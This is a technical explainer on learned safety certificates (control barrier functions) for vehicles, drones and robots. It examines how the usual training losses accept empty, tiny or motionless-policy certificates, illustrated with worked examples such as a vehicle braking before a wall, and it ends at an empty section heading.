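# Degenerate, Vacuous and Over-Conservative Solutions in Learned Safety Certificates

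## Safety certificates, safety filters and the largest certifiable set

A safety certificate is a function that marks out the states from which a controller can keep a machine out of danger for as long as it runs. Engineers use them on cars, walking robots, drones and aircraft. For a simple machine, they can write one down by hand or compute one on a grid. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin et al., 2023) puts the practical limit of grid methods at about five state variables, and its model of an F-16 jet has sixteen. A learned safety certificate is a function, usually a neural network, that researchers train to do the same job.

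Training usually penalizes violations of the conditions that define a certificate. A function can satisfy all of them and still be useless, because the set it certifies is empty or tiny, or because the machine must barely move to comply.

### A vehicle and a wall

The state of a system is the list of numbers that specifies its condition at a given moment, and the control input is the quantity the controller chooses. For a vehicle in front of a wall, the state consists of its distance p from the wall and its velocity v, which is negative when the vehicle moves toward the wall. The control input is the acceleration a, and the motor and brakes impose control limits of |a| ≤ 1 m/s². The equations of motion are dp/dt = v and dv/dt = a. The failure set, the states the vehicle must never enter, is p < 0.

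A set of states is forward invariant under a particular controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) distinguishes this from controlled invariance, which requires only that some allowed control can keep the system in the set. To guarantee safety for all time, a certificate needs a controlled invariant set that contains no failure states.

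The set of all states with p ≥ 0 does not qualify. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026), a tutorial on the misuse of certificates in robotics, gives a deliberately extreme example in which the vehicle touches the wall while moving toward it at the speed of light. Since p = 0, this state does not yet count as a collision, but no acceleration within the limits will prevent one.

The vehicle's braking distance determines the states from which it can avoid the wall. Under full braking (a = 1), its distance from the wall after time t is p + vt + t²/2. Every other allowed control leaves the vehicle at least as close to the wall at every later moment, so if full braking cannot avoid the wall, no control can. For negative v, the distance reaches its minimum of p − v²/2 at t = −v. The vehicle can therefore avoid the wall forever exactly when p ≥ 0 and, if v is negative, p ≥ v²/2. These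 states make up the largest certifiable set, also called the viability kernel or the maximal control invariant set. Kim gives the same result for a general acceleration limit u_max, as p ≥ v²/(2u_max).

The box with p between 0 and 2 and v between −2 and 2 has area 8. The states from which failure is unavoidable lie below the curve p = v²/2 for v between −2 and 0, and integrating v²/2 over that range gives an area of 4/3. The largest certifiable set fills the remaining 20/3, or 5/6 of the box. No valid certificate can cover more than that, and one that covers less excludes states that could be kept safe.

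### The barrier condition

For most systems nobody can check every possible future trajectory. A barrier function replaces that task with a test at each state separately. Write x for the state and h(x) for the function; the certified set is the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0. The usual setting is a system of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, in which f is the drift (what the system does with zero control) and g describes how the control u acts on it. The barrier condition requires that for every relevant state, which means at least every state in the certified set, some u within the control limits satisfies

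∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate of change of h as the system moves. On the right, α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, often α(h) = γh for a positive constant γ. At the boundary of the certified set, where h = 0, there must be a control that keeps h from falling. Further inside, h may fall, but the maximum allowed rate shrinks to zero as h approaches zero. With α(h) = γh, h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero.

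*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) states that if h meets the condition and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary, any Lipschitz continuous controller (one whose output changes at a bounded rate as the state changes) that satisfies the inequality keeps the system in the certified set. By the same theorem, if the condition also holds in a region around the set, these controllers bring the system back after noise or modelling error pushes it out.

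Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s that, for a system without controls, a set is invariant exactly when h does not decrease on its boundary. Later certificates required that h never decrease anywhere. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) objected in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that this is far too strict in the interior, since a vehicle that had backed away from the wall could never move closer again, however slowly it drove. Replacing the lower bound of zero on h's rate of change with −α(h) removes that restriction and still protects the boundary.

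For the vehicle, a suitable function is h = p − max(−v, 0)²/2, which is the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop. Its certified set is the largest certifiable set. When v is negative, the rate of change of h is −|v|(1 − a), which full braking makes zero. When v is zero or positive, the rate is v, so h does not decrease. Since −α(h) is at most zero wherever h ≥ 0, the barrier condition holds on the whole set for every choice of α. Lin and colleagues use the same function, with a second one for a wall on the opposite side, as an example of a valid certificate.

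### The safety filter

A certificate does its work through a safety filter. A nominal controller, which pursues the task and may ignore safety altogether, proposes a command u_nom. The filter looks for the nearest command that respects the barrier condition:

minimize ‖u − u_nom‖² over all u within the control limits,
subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

If u_nom already satisfies the constraint, the filter passes it through unchanged. The constraint is linear in u, so if the control limits are also linear, the filter solves a quadratic program, which computers can do quickly. Ames and colleagues report that related controllers ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

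For the vehicle approaching the wall, the constraint reduces to a ≥ 1 − α(h)/|v|. Suppose the vehicle is 1 metre away and closing at 1 metre per second. It needs half a metre to stop, so h = 0.5. With α(h) = 0.1h, the filter requires a ≥ 0.95, which is almost full braking. With α(h) = h, it requires a ≥ 0.5. With α(h) = 4h, the bound drops to −1, and the nominal controller can accelerate toward the wall at the maximum rate. All three filters protect the same certified set. Permissiveness, the extent to which a certificate and its filter leave safe states and safe controls available, therefore depends on α as well as on the set.

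A shallow α can exclude safe controls and, worse, can make the barrier condition fail on a set that the controls can keep invariant. Lin and colleagues study the system dx/dt = νx(1 − x²) + xu with |u| ≤ ν/4, whose controls can keep x between −1 and 1. With h = 1 − x², the barrier condition holds for α(h) = νh/2 but fails for α(h) = νh/4, which requires a stronger control than the system has. They call this representational infeasibility, meaning that the set can be kept invariant and a different h or α fixes the problem. They use the term intrinsic infeasibility when no allowed control can keep the set invariant. In that case changing h or α doesn't help, and the set or the actuators must change.

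Kim seems to give the opposite warning, that steep choices of α are hard to satisfy, but that warning concerns a different construction. Engineers often start from position alone, here h = p. Its rate of change, v, does not involve the acceleration, so they apply the condition twice. The first α then appears in the boundary of the certified set, which becomes v ≥ −αp for a linear α with slope α. A steeper slope enlarges this set, and past some point the set includes states from which the vehicle cannot stop. Kim simulated a robot with an acceleration limit of 5 m/s² among ten circular obstacles, with 100 trials per setting. The robot never collided when both slopes were 1 or 2, whatever its top speed, but it collided in 50% to 82% of trials when both were 5. Kim adds that the runs without collisions do not prove those settings valid.

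### Degenerate, vacuous and over-conservative certificates

A degenerate solution is a minimizer of the training loss that carries no information about safety. One example, described by So et al., arises when a network learns to predict the smallest safety margin that a fixed controller will ever reach. The natural training rule requires the prediction at a state to equal the smaller of the lowest margin over the next stretch of the trajectory and the prediction at the end of that stretch. A constant prediction lower than every margin in the data satisfies this rule exactly at every state but carries no information about the system.

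A vacuous certificate is one whose conditions hold because its certified set is empty or contains no state the system needs. In *Learning Performance-oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation*, Manda, Chen and Fazlyab (2024) trained a network on the barrier condition alone, for a system that moves like the vehicle above among several obstacles. The network violated the condition by only 0.00008 on average, the smallest violation of any method in the comparison, but its certified set had zero volume. A certificate can also be vacuous when its set is not empty. Subtracting 10 from the vehicle's barrier function gives a result that is still valid but certifies nothing within 10 metres of the wall, which makes it useless for a vehicle that works in a two-metre bay.

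An over-conservative certificate is valid and contains useful states, but it excludes many other safe states or forbids many safe controls. One example, found by So and colleagues, comes from the position-based construction. To hold the line v = −αp, the vehicle needs a braking acceleration of α²p, which exceeds the limit of 1 once p is larger than 1/α². With no cap on the distance, only α = 0 is valid, and the certified set shrinks to p ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, so the vehicle may stand still or back away but never approach the wall. This set fills half of the box, although 5/6 could be certified. It excludes a vehicle two metres from the wall that moves forward at one centimetre per second and could stop within a twentieth of a millimetre.

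A function can be both degenerate and vacuous, because "degenerate" describes its relation to the loss and "vacuous" describes what its set contains. For example, if the data include any collision, the constant prediction must be negative, so it certifies no state.

### Vacuous truth in formal verification

A statement of the form "if A, then B" is vacuously true when A never occurs. The barrier condition has this form: if a state lies in the certified set, then some allowed control keeps h from falling too fast. An empty set therefore satisfies the condition. In the control theory, Ames and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the certified set has a nonempty interior, but a training loss does not include that assumption unless someone adds it.

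Computer scientists who verify hardware and software designs met the same difficulty in the 1990s. They use model checkers, programs that test whether a model of a design satisfies a specification, typically a statement about what must happen over time. A design with a broken request line vacuously passes the specification "every request eventually receives a grant", because no request ever arrives. In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, Kupferman and Vardi (1999) argued for suspecting an error even when the check succeeds. They note in the abstract that most tools at the time provided no witness, meaning a concrete run to inspect, when a specification passed. They also credit Beer and colleagues with an earlier method that detects vacuous passes and generates "interesting witnesses" for the genuine ones.

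One common test for vacuity replaces part of the specification and checks whether the verdict changes. The same test works for certificates. An empty certified set would still pass if we replaced the barrier condition with a requirement that h grow by a million per second at every certified state, because the set contains no states to check. In model checking, an interesting witness is an execution that satisfies the specification non-vacuously. The counterpart for a certificate is a state inside the certified set that the machine needs for its task.

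The later paper *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes reports that engineers do not regard every vacuity in a real design as a problem, and that some definitions make vacuity computationally demanding to detect. Similarly, in control, it does no harm for a certificate to leave out states the machine never visits, so the size of a certified set is only a rough measure of its usefulness.

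### Why validity and size need not conflict

A certificate can cover a larger set without losing validity, up to the largest certifiable set. Ames and colleagues give a converse to the safety theorem that shows this. Suppose a closed and bounded set consists of the states where some differentiable function h is at least zero, and the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary. If any controller can keep the system in that set, then h satisfies the barrier condition there for a suitable α and is a valid certificate, however large the set is.

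The assumptions matter in edge cases. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues gives an example of an unbounded invariant set whose defining function h does not satisfy the barrier condition for any α, because at a fixed value of h, the function can decrease arbitrarily fast far from the origin. The largest certifiable set may also have corners, and a smooth network might have to exclude a small region near them. Neither exception explains a set of zero volume.

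Researchers have recognized for some time that the certified set should be large. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, an early work on learned barrier functions, Robey, Hu and colleagues asked for a certified set with "a sufficiently large volume" of safe states for the task. Manda and colleagues formulate the goal as an optimization problem of maximizing the certified set's volume, subject to the constraints that the set avoid the failure set and that the barrier condition hold.

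Training can produce a set that is smaller or larger than the largest certifiable set. In the comparison by Manda and colleagues, the network trained on the barrier condition alone certified none of the obstacle-free region. Two other learned methods certified 98% and 100% of it, with average violations of 0.195 and 0.177. Those sets are too large, because a system with limited acceleration cannot always stop in time when it is moving fast near an obstacle. Their proposed method certified 62%, with an average violation of 0.011. The barrier condition does not force the set to be empty or too large, so the cause must lie in how people train certificates, beginning with the loss.

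## Why the usual training losses accept empty and tiny safe sets

Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, a number that measures how far the current function is from what researchers want. For barrier functions, the loss usually measures violations of the conditions in the definition. Many functions reach a loss of zero, the minimum, including some that certify no states as safe.

### The validity loss

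So and colleagues write the usual loss as the sum of two penalties. With the certified set at h ≥ 0, it becomes

L(h) = Σ [ε + h(x)]₊ over sampled failure states
  + Σ [−ḣ(x) − c·h(x)]₊ over sampled states in general.

The bracket [z]₊, called a hinge, equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The first sum penalizes every failure state where h is higher than −ε, where ε is a small positive margin. In the second sum, ḣ is the rate of change of h under a controller that researchers either fix in advance or train with h, and c is the slope of α, so α(h) = ch. This sum penalizes every state where h falls faster than the barrier condition allows. A loss that penalizes only such violations is a validity loss.

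Hinge losses do not reward meeting a condition by a wide margin. Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025) chose them for that reason in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, because every term can then reach zero and training need not trade one condition against another. Their training program stops as soon as the total loss is zero on all samples. If the loss contains only the two sums above, it can be zero both for a function that certifies most of the safe states and for one that certifies none.

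Training losses still usually target validity. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses hinge penalties of the same kind. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves that zero loss guarantees a safe controller for the networks it trains. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) constructs a loss for which reaching zero proves validity, with no separate verification step. These results make zero loss stronger evidence that a certificate is valid, but not that the certified set is large.

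Some researchers include every sampled state in the second sum, and others include only the states where h is currently at least zero. Each choice allows a different kind of useless function.

### When the condition applies only inside the certified set

The safety guarantee needs the barrier condition only at certified states. In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained barrier functions and controllers together for teams of ground robots and drones. The second sum in their training loss includes a state only if h ≥ 0 there.

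The constant function h = −1 is both degenerate and vacuous, yet its loss is exactly zero for every system, controller and failure set. Every failure state has a value below −ε, so the first sum is zero. No state has h ≥ 0, so the second sum has no terms.

Gradient descent can move toward an empty safe set. Lowering the network's output everywhere reduces the first penalty and removes states from the second sum once their values fall below zero. When the output is below −ε at every sample, all the hinge terms are flat, so the gradient is zero and training no longer changes the output. Qin and colleagues prevent this by adding a third penalty for any initial state the network does not certify.

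Shakhesi and colleagues use a more elaborate version. Their loss penalizes breaking the barrier condition at sampled states inside the certified set. Outside the set, it penalizes satisfying the condition, because a state that could satisfy it might belong inside. This pushes the boundary outward, but the constant h = −1 still incurs no penalty. The condition requires h to rise wherever it is negative, and a constant never rises, so every state outside the set fails the condition. Their method rules out the constant with another term, which requires either a minimum area for the certified set or the inclusion of chosen initial states.

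Even a proof that covers every state between the samples does not rule out an empty safe set. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, divide the state space into small simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) and fit a function h that is linear on each. They prove that h is a valid certificate but note that its safe set can still be empty. A version of the barrier condition applies at every state, but its coefficient can differ between simplices. Where h is negative, a coefficient of 2 requires only that the next value of h be above twice the current one. The constant function h = −1, whose safe set is empty, meets this requirement because −1 is greater than −2. After finding a valid function, their algorithm therefore switches to an objective that enlarges the safe set.

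### When the condition applies everywhere

So and colleagues take the second sum over the whole sampled state space, with one fixed c. The constant function h = −1 then violates the condition. Where h is negative, the condition requires ḣ ≥ c|h|, but a constant has ḣ = 0, so h = −1 falls short by c at every sample.

The negative of a Lyapunov function can make the total loss zero. A Lyapunov function V measures how far a system is from a resting state. It is zero at that state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing under a suitable controller. Suppose V decays at least at a rate ĉ greater than c, so that dV/dt ≤ −ĉV, and set h = −V. Then ḣ is at least ĉV, while the condition requires only cV, so the second sum is zero. If the failure states lie some distance from the resting state, multiplying V by a large enough constant brings h below −ε at all of them without changing the decay rate,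 and the total loss is then zero. The certified set, where −V ≥ 0, contains only the resting state. For a drone, this could mean a certificate that covers only hovering motionless at one point.

So and colleagues go a step further. They state that if one subtracts a small enough positive constant d, the function h = −V − d also has zero loss, although its certified set is empty. This is nearly true. The left side of the condition is still at least ĉV, but the right side is now c(V + d). The condition is therefore guaranteed where

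V ≥ cd/(ĉ − c).

Closer to the resting state, ḣ can fall short of the condition by up to cd − (ĉ − c)V. The shortfall is largest at the resting state, where it equals cd. No choice of V avoids this, because if h reaches its maximum of −d at a state inside the region, its gradient there is zero. Then ḣ is also zero, but the condition requires ḣ to be at least cd.

Sampling can easily miss the shortfall. For example, the system dx/dt = −x in each coordinate returns to rest by itself, and its squared distance from the origin, V, decays at the rate ĉ = 2. With c = 1 and d = 0.01, the condition fails only within 0.1 of the origin. If each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1, this ball fills 0.8% of the region in two dimensions but only 0.003% in four. Ten thousand uniformly random samples in four dimensions all miss the ball about 73% of the time, and the measured loss is then exactly zero. A sample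 that lands in the ball adds at most 0.01 to the sum.

Small violations of this kind survive training in practice. In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Dawson, Qin and colleagues applied a decrease condition at randomly sampled states and found that the trained function still violated it slightly on a sparse subset of the state space. Their certificates were not empty, because their loss also contained a term for safe states.

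An empty set can have exactly zero loss if h has no maximum. For the vehicle and the wall, let the controller always accelerate away from the wall at a = 1, and let h = −e^(−cv). Then ḣ = ce^(−cv), which is exactly −ch, so the condition holds at every position and speed. But h is negative everywhere, so its safe set is empty. As the vehicle speeds away, h climbs toward zero without reaching it. At speeds up to 2 m/s, h is at most −e^(−2c), so it meets the margin at the failure states if ε is smaller than e^(−2c). Multiplying h by a large enough constant meets any larger margin. The claim by So and colleagues that this loss accepts empty sets is therefore correct, although their own example depends on a gap in the samples.

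Applying the condition everywhere also penalizes good certificates. The function h = p − max(−v, 0)²/2 certifies the largest possible set and satisfies the condition everywhere in it. At states outside that set where the vehicle is moving toward the wall too fast to stop, full braking only keeps h constant, but the condition requires h to rise at a rate of c|h|. This ideal function therefore has a positive loss, while −e^(−cv) has zero loss.

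Changing the shape of h does not fully solve this. If the condition holds everywhere, a trajectory that starts with h between −ε and 0 keeps h above −ε from then on, so it never reaches a failure state, where h is −ε or lower. The system can therefore avoid failure from every state with h > −ε. For a continuous h, this leaves a layer of safe but uncertified states between the certified set and the states from which failure is unavoidable. Because ε is usually small (Qin and colleagues, and Dawson and colleagues, use about 0.01), the layer can be thin, but only if h is steep there. Shakhesi and colleagues make a related objection that choosing a region in advance and applying the condition at every sample in it makes the result more conservative, and that a suitable region may be impossible to find for some applications.

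### Equal loss for every braking strength

Besides the extreme cases of empty sets and single points, the vehicle has a range of valid certificates, with sets from the largest certifiable one to one that is nearly useless. Suppose a certificate assumes that the vehicle can brake at only b m/s², although it can actually brake at 1 m/s². Its barrier function is then h = p − v²/(2b) when v is negative and h = p otherwise, and the certified set contains the states where h ≥ 0.

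For negative v, the rate of change of h is |v|(a/b − 1). Braking at a = b makes this zero, and the vehicle can brake this hard for every b between 0 and 1. When v is zero or positive, h does not fall. If the second sum covers only certified states and ε is zero, every such b gives a valid certificate with zero loss.

In the same box as before (p from 0 to 2, v from −2 to 2), which has area 8, the half with v ≥ 0 is always certified. The certified part of the half with negative v has area (8/3)√b, so the certified share of the box is 1/2 + √b/3.

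| Assumed braking b (m/s²) | Loss | Certified share of the box | Top approach speed 1 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 83% | 1.41 m/s |
| 0.25 | 0 | 67% | 0.71 m/s |
| 0.01 | 0 | 53% | 0.14 m/s |
| approaching 0 | 0 | approaching 50% | approaching 0 |

The limit is the set certified by So and colleagues' hand-built barrier, which allows no movement toward the wall. Training that stops at zero loss can end anywhere in this range, depending on the network's initial weights and the optimization path.

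The share also understates the difference for a vehicle that has to work near the wall. Between the first row and the third, the share falls only from 83% to 53%, while the permitted approach speed falls by a factor of ten.

The loss penalizes values of b that are too large but not values that are too small. If b is greater than 1, h falls on the boundary at the rate |v|(1 − 1/b) even under full braking, which the condition forbids.

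If the second sum covers every state in the box, the loss favors smaller sets. For the loss to be zero, every state outside the certified set must then satisfy |v|(1/b − 1) ≥ c|h|. This condition is hardest to meet at p = 0 and v = −2, where it requires b ≤ 1 − c. With c = 0.5, the loss is zero only for b up to 0.5, and these certificates cover at most 74% of the box. The valid certificates with b between 0.5 and 1 cover more but have a positive loss.

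### Labelling some states as safe

The common remedy adds a third sum,

Σ [−h(x)]₊ over states labelled safe,

which charges for every labelled state that the network leaves uncertified. The constant −1 now costs 1 per label, and h = −V costs V at each labelled state. Another remedy, used in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2022), adds a volume term that rewards a larger set without naming particular states.

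Labeling states as safe requires knowing in advance that they are safe. Strong and colleagues sort earlier methods by whether they assume the safe set is fully or partly known before training. The best possible labels would mark the whole largest certifiable set, but, as So and colleagues point out, the computation that finds this set also produces a barrier function, so there would be no reason to train a network.

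Labels come from several sources. Qin and colleagues use the system's initial states. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* likewise uses an initial set, which the user supplies along with the unsafe set. Using initial states is reasonable when a machine always starts from known conditions, such as a drone on its launch pad, although a start without a collision does not guarantee that the controls can prevent one later. Dawson and colleagues take both a safe set and an unsafe set as given and leave a gap between them where the network can place the boundary.

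Safe labels can also come from simulation. So and colleagues describe earlier work that ran the nominal controller from each state for a fixed number of steps and used the outcome to choose the safe states. This method can label unsafe states safe and miss states that are safe. Suppose the nominal controller lets the vehicle coast. A vehicle that starts 1.5 metres from the wall and moves toward it at 2 m/s is still half a metre away after half a second, so a half-second simulation labels the starting state safe, even though the vehicle needs 2 metres to stop. A 15-second simulation catches this collision but can miss safe states. A vehicle that starts 1 metre from the wall and moves toward it at 0.1 m/s hits it after 10 seconds of coasting, so the starting state gets no safe label, even though the vehicle could have stopped within 5 millimetres.

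A better simulation tries several manoeuvres. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) labels a state safe if at least one manoeuvre from a fixed library keeps the system clear of obstacles for T seconds. Adding manoeuvres can only add safe labels, and the set labelled safe grows toward the largest certifiable set. For the vehicle, full braking alone gives perfect labels in the box if T is at least 2 seconds, the longest time the vehicle needs to stop. With gentle braking alone, at 0.25 m/s², the safe labels cover 67% of the box, however far T exceeds the stopping time. If T is shorter than the stopping time, some states labelled safe lead to a later collision.

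That method also replaces the hinges with regression. The network learns a target value at each labelled state, and errors in either direction add to the loss, including outputs that are too low at safe states. Because the fit is imperfect, the method certifies only states where h exceeds a margin η, set to the smallest value that produces no misses on labelled states held back from training. A larger η reduces misses but excludes some safe states.

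### Labels that cover too much

If the labels include states from which failure is unavoidable, no function can satisfy all three terms. In an example from So and colleagues with a vehicle of this kind, the trained network's safe set is larger than the largest certifiable set, and the network violates the barrier condition as a result.

A calculation shows how far it can go. Label the entire box safe, including the sixth of it from which a collision is unavoidable. Consider the functions with assumed braking b, but now let b exceed 1, and give the label term a weight w relative to the barrier term. Take c = 1 and full braking, and replace the sums with integrals over the box. The label term is 4w/(5b²), because a larger b leaves fewer labelled states outside the set. The barrier term is (4/3)(1 − 1/b)². The total is lowest at

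b = 1 + 0.6w.

With equal weights, the function with the lowest loss corresponds to brakes 60% stronger than the real ones. It certifies 90% of the box, although only 83% is safe. Reducing w shrinks this error but does not eliminate it as long as w is positive. As b rises slightly above 1, the label term falls in proportion to the increase, while the barrier term grows only with its square, so a slightly oversized set always has a lower loss than the correct one.

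Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may have no common solution when the system is complex or the networks are not flexible enough. Their controller therefore searches at run time for a small correction to each command that reduces the violation of these conditions. This helps, but it cannot prevent a collision that no allowed control could prevent.

One way to find and repair bad labels is to check where the trained barrier function violates the barrier conditions. *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions* (2022) describes a self-driving controller whose first barrier function, trained on the original safe data, violated the conditions on more than half of the area tested. The method then relabelled the violating states as safe or unsafe, retrained the barrier function on the amended data, and repeated the process. The final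 function came much closer to a valid boundary. This procedure corrects labels that conflict with the barrier conditions, but it isn't designed to find unlabelled safe states, because they cause no conflict.

### Labels that cover too little

If a small part of the safe states is correctly labelled, the certified set must contain at least that part to reach zero loss. If the labels for the vehicle come from a driver who never brakes harder than 0.25 m/s², every b from 0.25 to 1 has zero loss. Training can no longer end with an empty set, but it can end with a set that covers 67% of the box as easily as one that covers 83%. According to So and colleagues, a labelled set that is too small often leads to a small invariant set.

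Expert demonstrations usually cover only a fraction of the safe states. Robey and colleagues draw a small ball around every demonstrated state and treat the union of these balls as the region to learn. They then place artificial unsafe labels in a layer around this region, which forces h below zero there. The certified set must therefore lie inside the demonstrated region, even if the system could also stay safe outside it.

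In their two-dimensional test, a state counted as a failure if either coordinate exceeded 1. The safe labels lay on circles with radii of about 0.27 to 0.33, and the unsafe labels on circles with radii of 0.1 and 0.5. The certified set therefore had to fit in the ring between the unsafe circles, which has an area of about 0.75, while the region without failure states extends without limit in two directions. The centre of the ring is also safe, and Robey and colleagues show that the artificial unsafe labels there are unnecessary if every path from the centre to a failure state must pass through the certified ring.

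The margins in the loss reduce the set further. Robey and colleagues require h to be at least γ_safe at safe labels and at most −γ_unsafe at unsafe ones, and their proof needs a limit L on how steeply h can change. The two kinds of label must then be at least (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L apart, so safe labels closer than this to the unsafe layer have to be dropped. In exchange, the certified set has a guaranteed minimum volume because it contains the balls around all the remaining safe labels. In a simulation of two aircraft, the margins were 3.0 and 0.5. With a slope limit of 10, for example, the required gap would be 0.35, against a minimum separation between the aircraft of 0.5. The learned barriers kept the aircraft separated for every starting position tested, but a barrier derived by hand let them pass closer to each other.

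In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) measured how much the choice of labels matters by comparing several ways to label states. One was ROCBF, a later method by Robey and colleagues that treats the outermost demonstrated states as unsafe instead of sampling new ones around them. Yang and Sibai's own method compares the expert with a nominal controller that ignores safety, and infers that a region is unsafe if the nominal controller enters it but the expert avoids it. As a reference, they trained a network on correct labels, taken from the barrier function that had generated the demonstrations or from one trained for that purpose.

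Their simplest task isolates the effect of the labels. A robot has to cross a square with a round obstacle in the middle. The robot can stop instantly, so every state outside the obstacle is safe. A run succeeded if the robot came within 0.1 of its goal in 300 time steps. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded, then the percentage that ended in a collision.

| Task | ROCBF labels | Inferred from the expert | Correct labels |
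|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 9.8 / 0 | 80.6 / 0 | 86.2 / 0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 95.0 / 5.0 | 99.8 / 0.2 | 99.4 / 0.6 |
| Car at constant speed | 6.4 / 69.3 | 97.6 / 1.8 | 99.6 / 0.3 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 0 / 75.0 | 77.2 / 17.1 | 98.0 / 1.5 |

In the first row, no method caused a collision, so all three would look perfect if judged by collision rate alone. But with ROCBF labels, the robot failed to reach its goal in 90% of runs. Yang and Sibai attribute this to the method's conservatism in classifying part of the region that the expert drove through as unsafe. With the same labelling method, the car and the drone, which cannot stop instantly, collided in most runs. Poor labels can therefore reduce safety as well as usefulness.

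The inferred labels may mark a place as unsafe if the expert avoids it for reasons unrelated to safety, or if the demonstrations never cover it. In the first task, the learned constraint excluded harmless areas far from the obstacle because the demonstrations were concentrated around it. The results also depend strongly on the threshold that separates safe from unsafe labels, which Yang and Sibai tuned for each task. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) learns a barrier function while learning to imitate the expert, without safety labels or records of the expert's actions, so its results depend even more on what the expert happened to do.

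In the first task, the robot trained on correct labels never collided, but in 14% of runs it still did not reach its goal in time.

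## Certificates that hold because the controller hardly moves

Safe-state labels affect which states a network certifies, but they don't make the controller move the system within the certified set. This matters most when researchers train the controller and the certificate together, as Qin and colleagues did for teams of robots and drones. The controller is then also a neural network, usually called a policy and written π(x).

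In joint training, the loss tests the barrier condition only at the policy's own command:

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)π(x)) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Training can lower this loss by changing either h or the machine's behaviour, and doing nothing is often the easiest behaviour to certify.

### A robot that can stand still

When a robot's velocity is its control input, dx/dt = u, the policy π(x) = 0 keeps the robot still, so h stays constant and the left side of the condition is zero. The right side is zero or negative wherever h ≥ 0, so the condition holds at every certified state for every function h. The total loss is then zero for any h that is below −ε at the failure states and at least zero at the states labelled safe.

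Neither labels nor a demand for a larger certified set excludes a policy that keeps the robot still. In a 10 by 10 metre room with a round obstacle of radius 1 metre, about 97 square metres are free, and a certificate for the motionless policy can cover nearly all of them. The certificate is valid because a robot that stays still does not hit a fixed obstacle. However, the claim that every journey is free of collisions holds only vacuously, since the robot makes no journeys. In the same way, a design with a broken request line satisfies the property that every request is granted because it never receives a request.

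Applying the condition at every state, including uncertified ones, changes little. The policy then has to move away from the obstacle where h is negative, but it can remain stationary everywhere else, in which case a robot that starts in the certified set never moves.

Many policies that move the robot also have zero loss, but raising the speed never lowers the loss. Suppose the policy commands s·u₀(x), where u₀ is a fixed pattern of movement and s is a speed factor. At a certified state with α(h) = ch, the penalty is [−s∇h·u₀ − ch]₊. If u₀ does not lower h, the penalty is zero at every speed. If u₀ lowers h, the penalty is zero up to some speed and grows beyond it. For a given h, gradient descent on this term can therefore slow the robot down but cannot speed it up.

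For example, suppose a robot approaches a wall at a constant speed s, with h = p (its distance from the wall) and c = 1. The penalty is s − p at every distance below s, which adds up to s²/2, so only s = 0 eliminates it. A policy that can vary its speed can also eliminate the penalty by keeping to s far from the wall and slowing to p metres per second close to it. How slow a trained robot becomes therefore depends partly on how finely its network can vary speed with position.

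### Systems that cannot simply stop

The vehicle from the first section has drift, meaning it keeps rolling at zero acceleration. A policy that always commands a = 0 would hit the wall from many states, so training has to find one that brakes. Braking fully until the vehicle stops and then commanding a = 0 keeps the whole largest certifiable set invariant and has zero loss. With this policy, a vehicle that starts 2 metres from the wall and approaches at 1 m/s stops after half a metre and stays there. The labels help here because they can force the policy to brake hard enough, but they do not require it to drive on afterwards.

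A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so the closest it can come to standing still is circling. At 20 m/s with a maximum turn rate of 0.5 radians per second, the tightest circle has a radius of 40 metres. In open air, a policy that circles forever has the same zero loss as one that follows a route. If the aircraft is flying parallel to a wall 60 metres to its left, circling left would hit the wall, but circling right is safe. Labels can rule out circling only where no circle fits, such as in a long corridor 70 metres wide.

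This problem can also occur with a car that travels at constant speed, as Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*. Their car had to follow a straight path. Its state was its sideways distance from the path and its heading error, and it counted as unsafe if the distance exceeded 5 or the heading error exceeded 90 degrees. They trained a small policy network and a barrier network together until the loss was zero, and a solver then proved that the barrier conditions held everywhere. The controller was provably safe for every start within 1 unit of the path and about 11 degrees of its direction. But in a simulation that began 1 unit away, the car stayed far from the path, though always less than 5 units away.

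The choice of state variables helps explain this. A car driving parallel to the path keeps a constant distance from it and a heading error of zero, so in these variables it is motionless, however far it is from the path. The loss required h to rise (at a rate of at least 0.01 in the verified version) only in a narrow band around the boundary of the certified set, so the car could settle anywhere further inside the set.

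### The freezing robot

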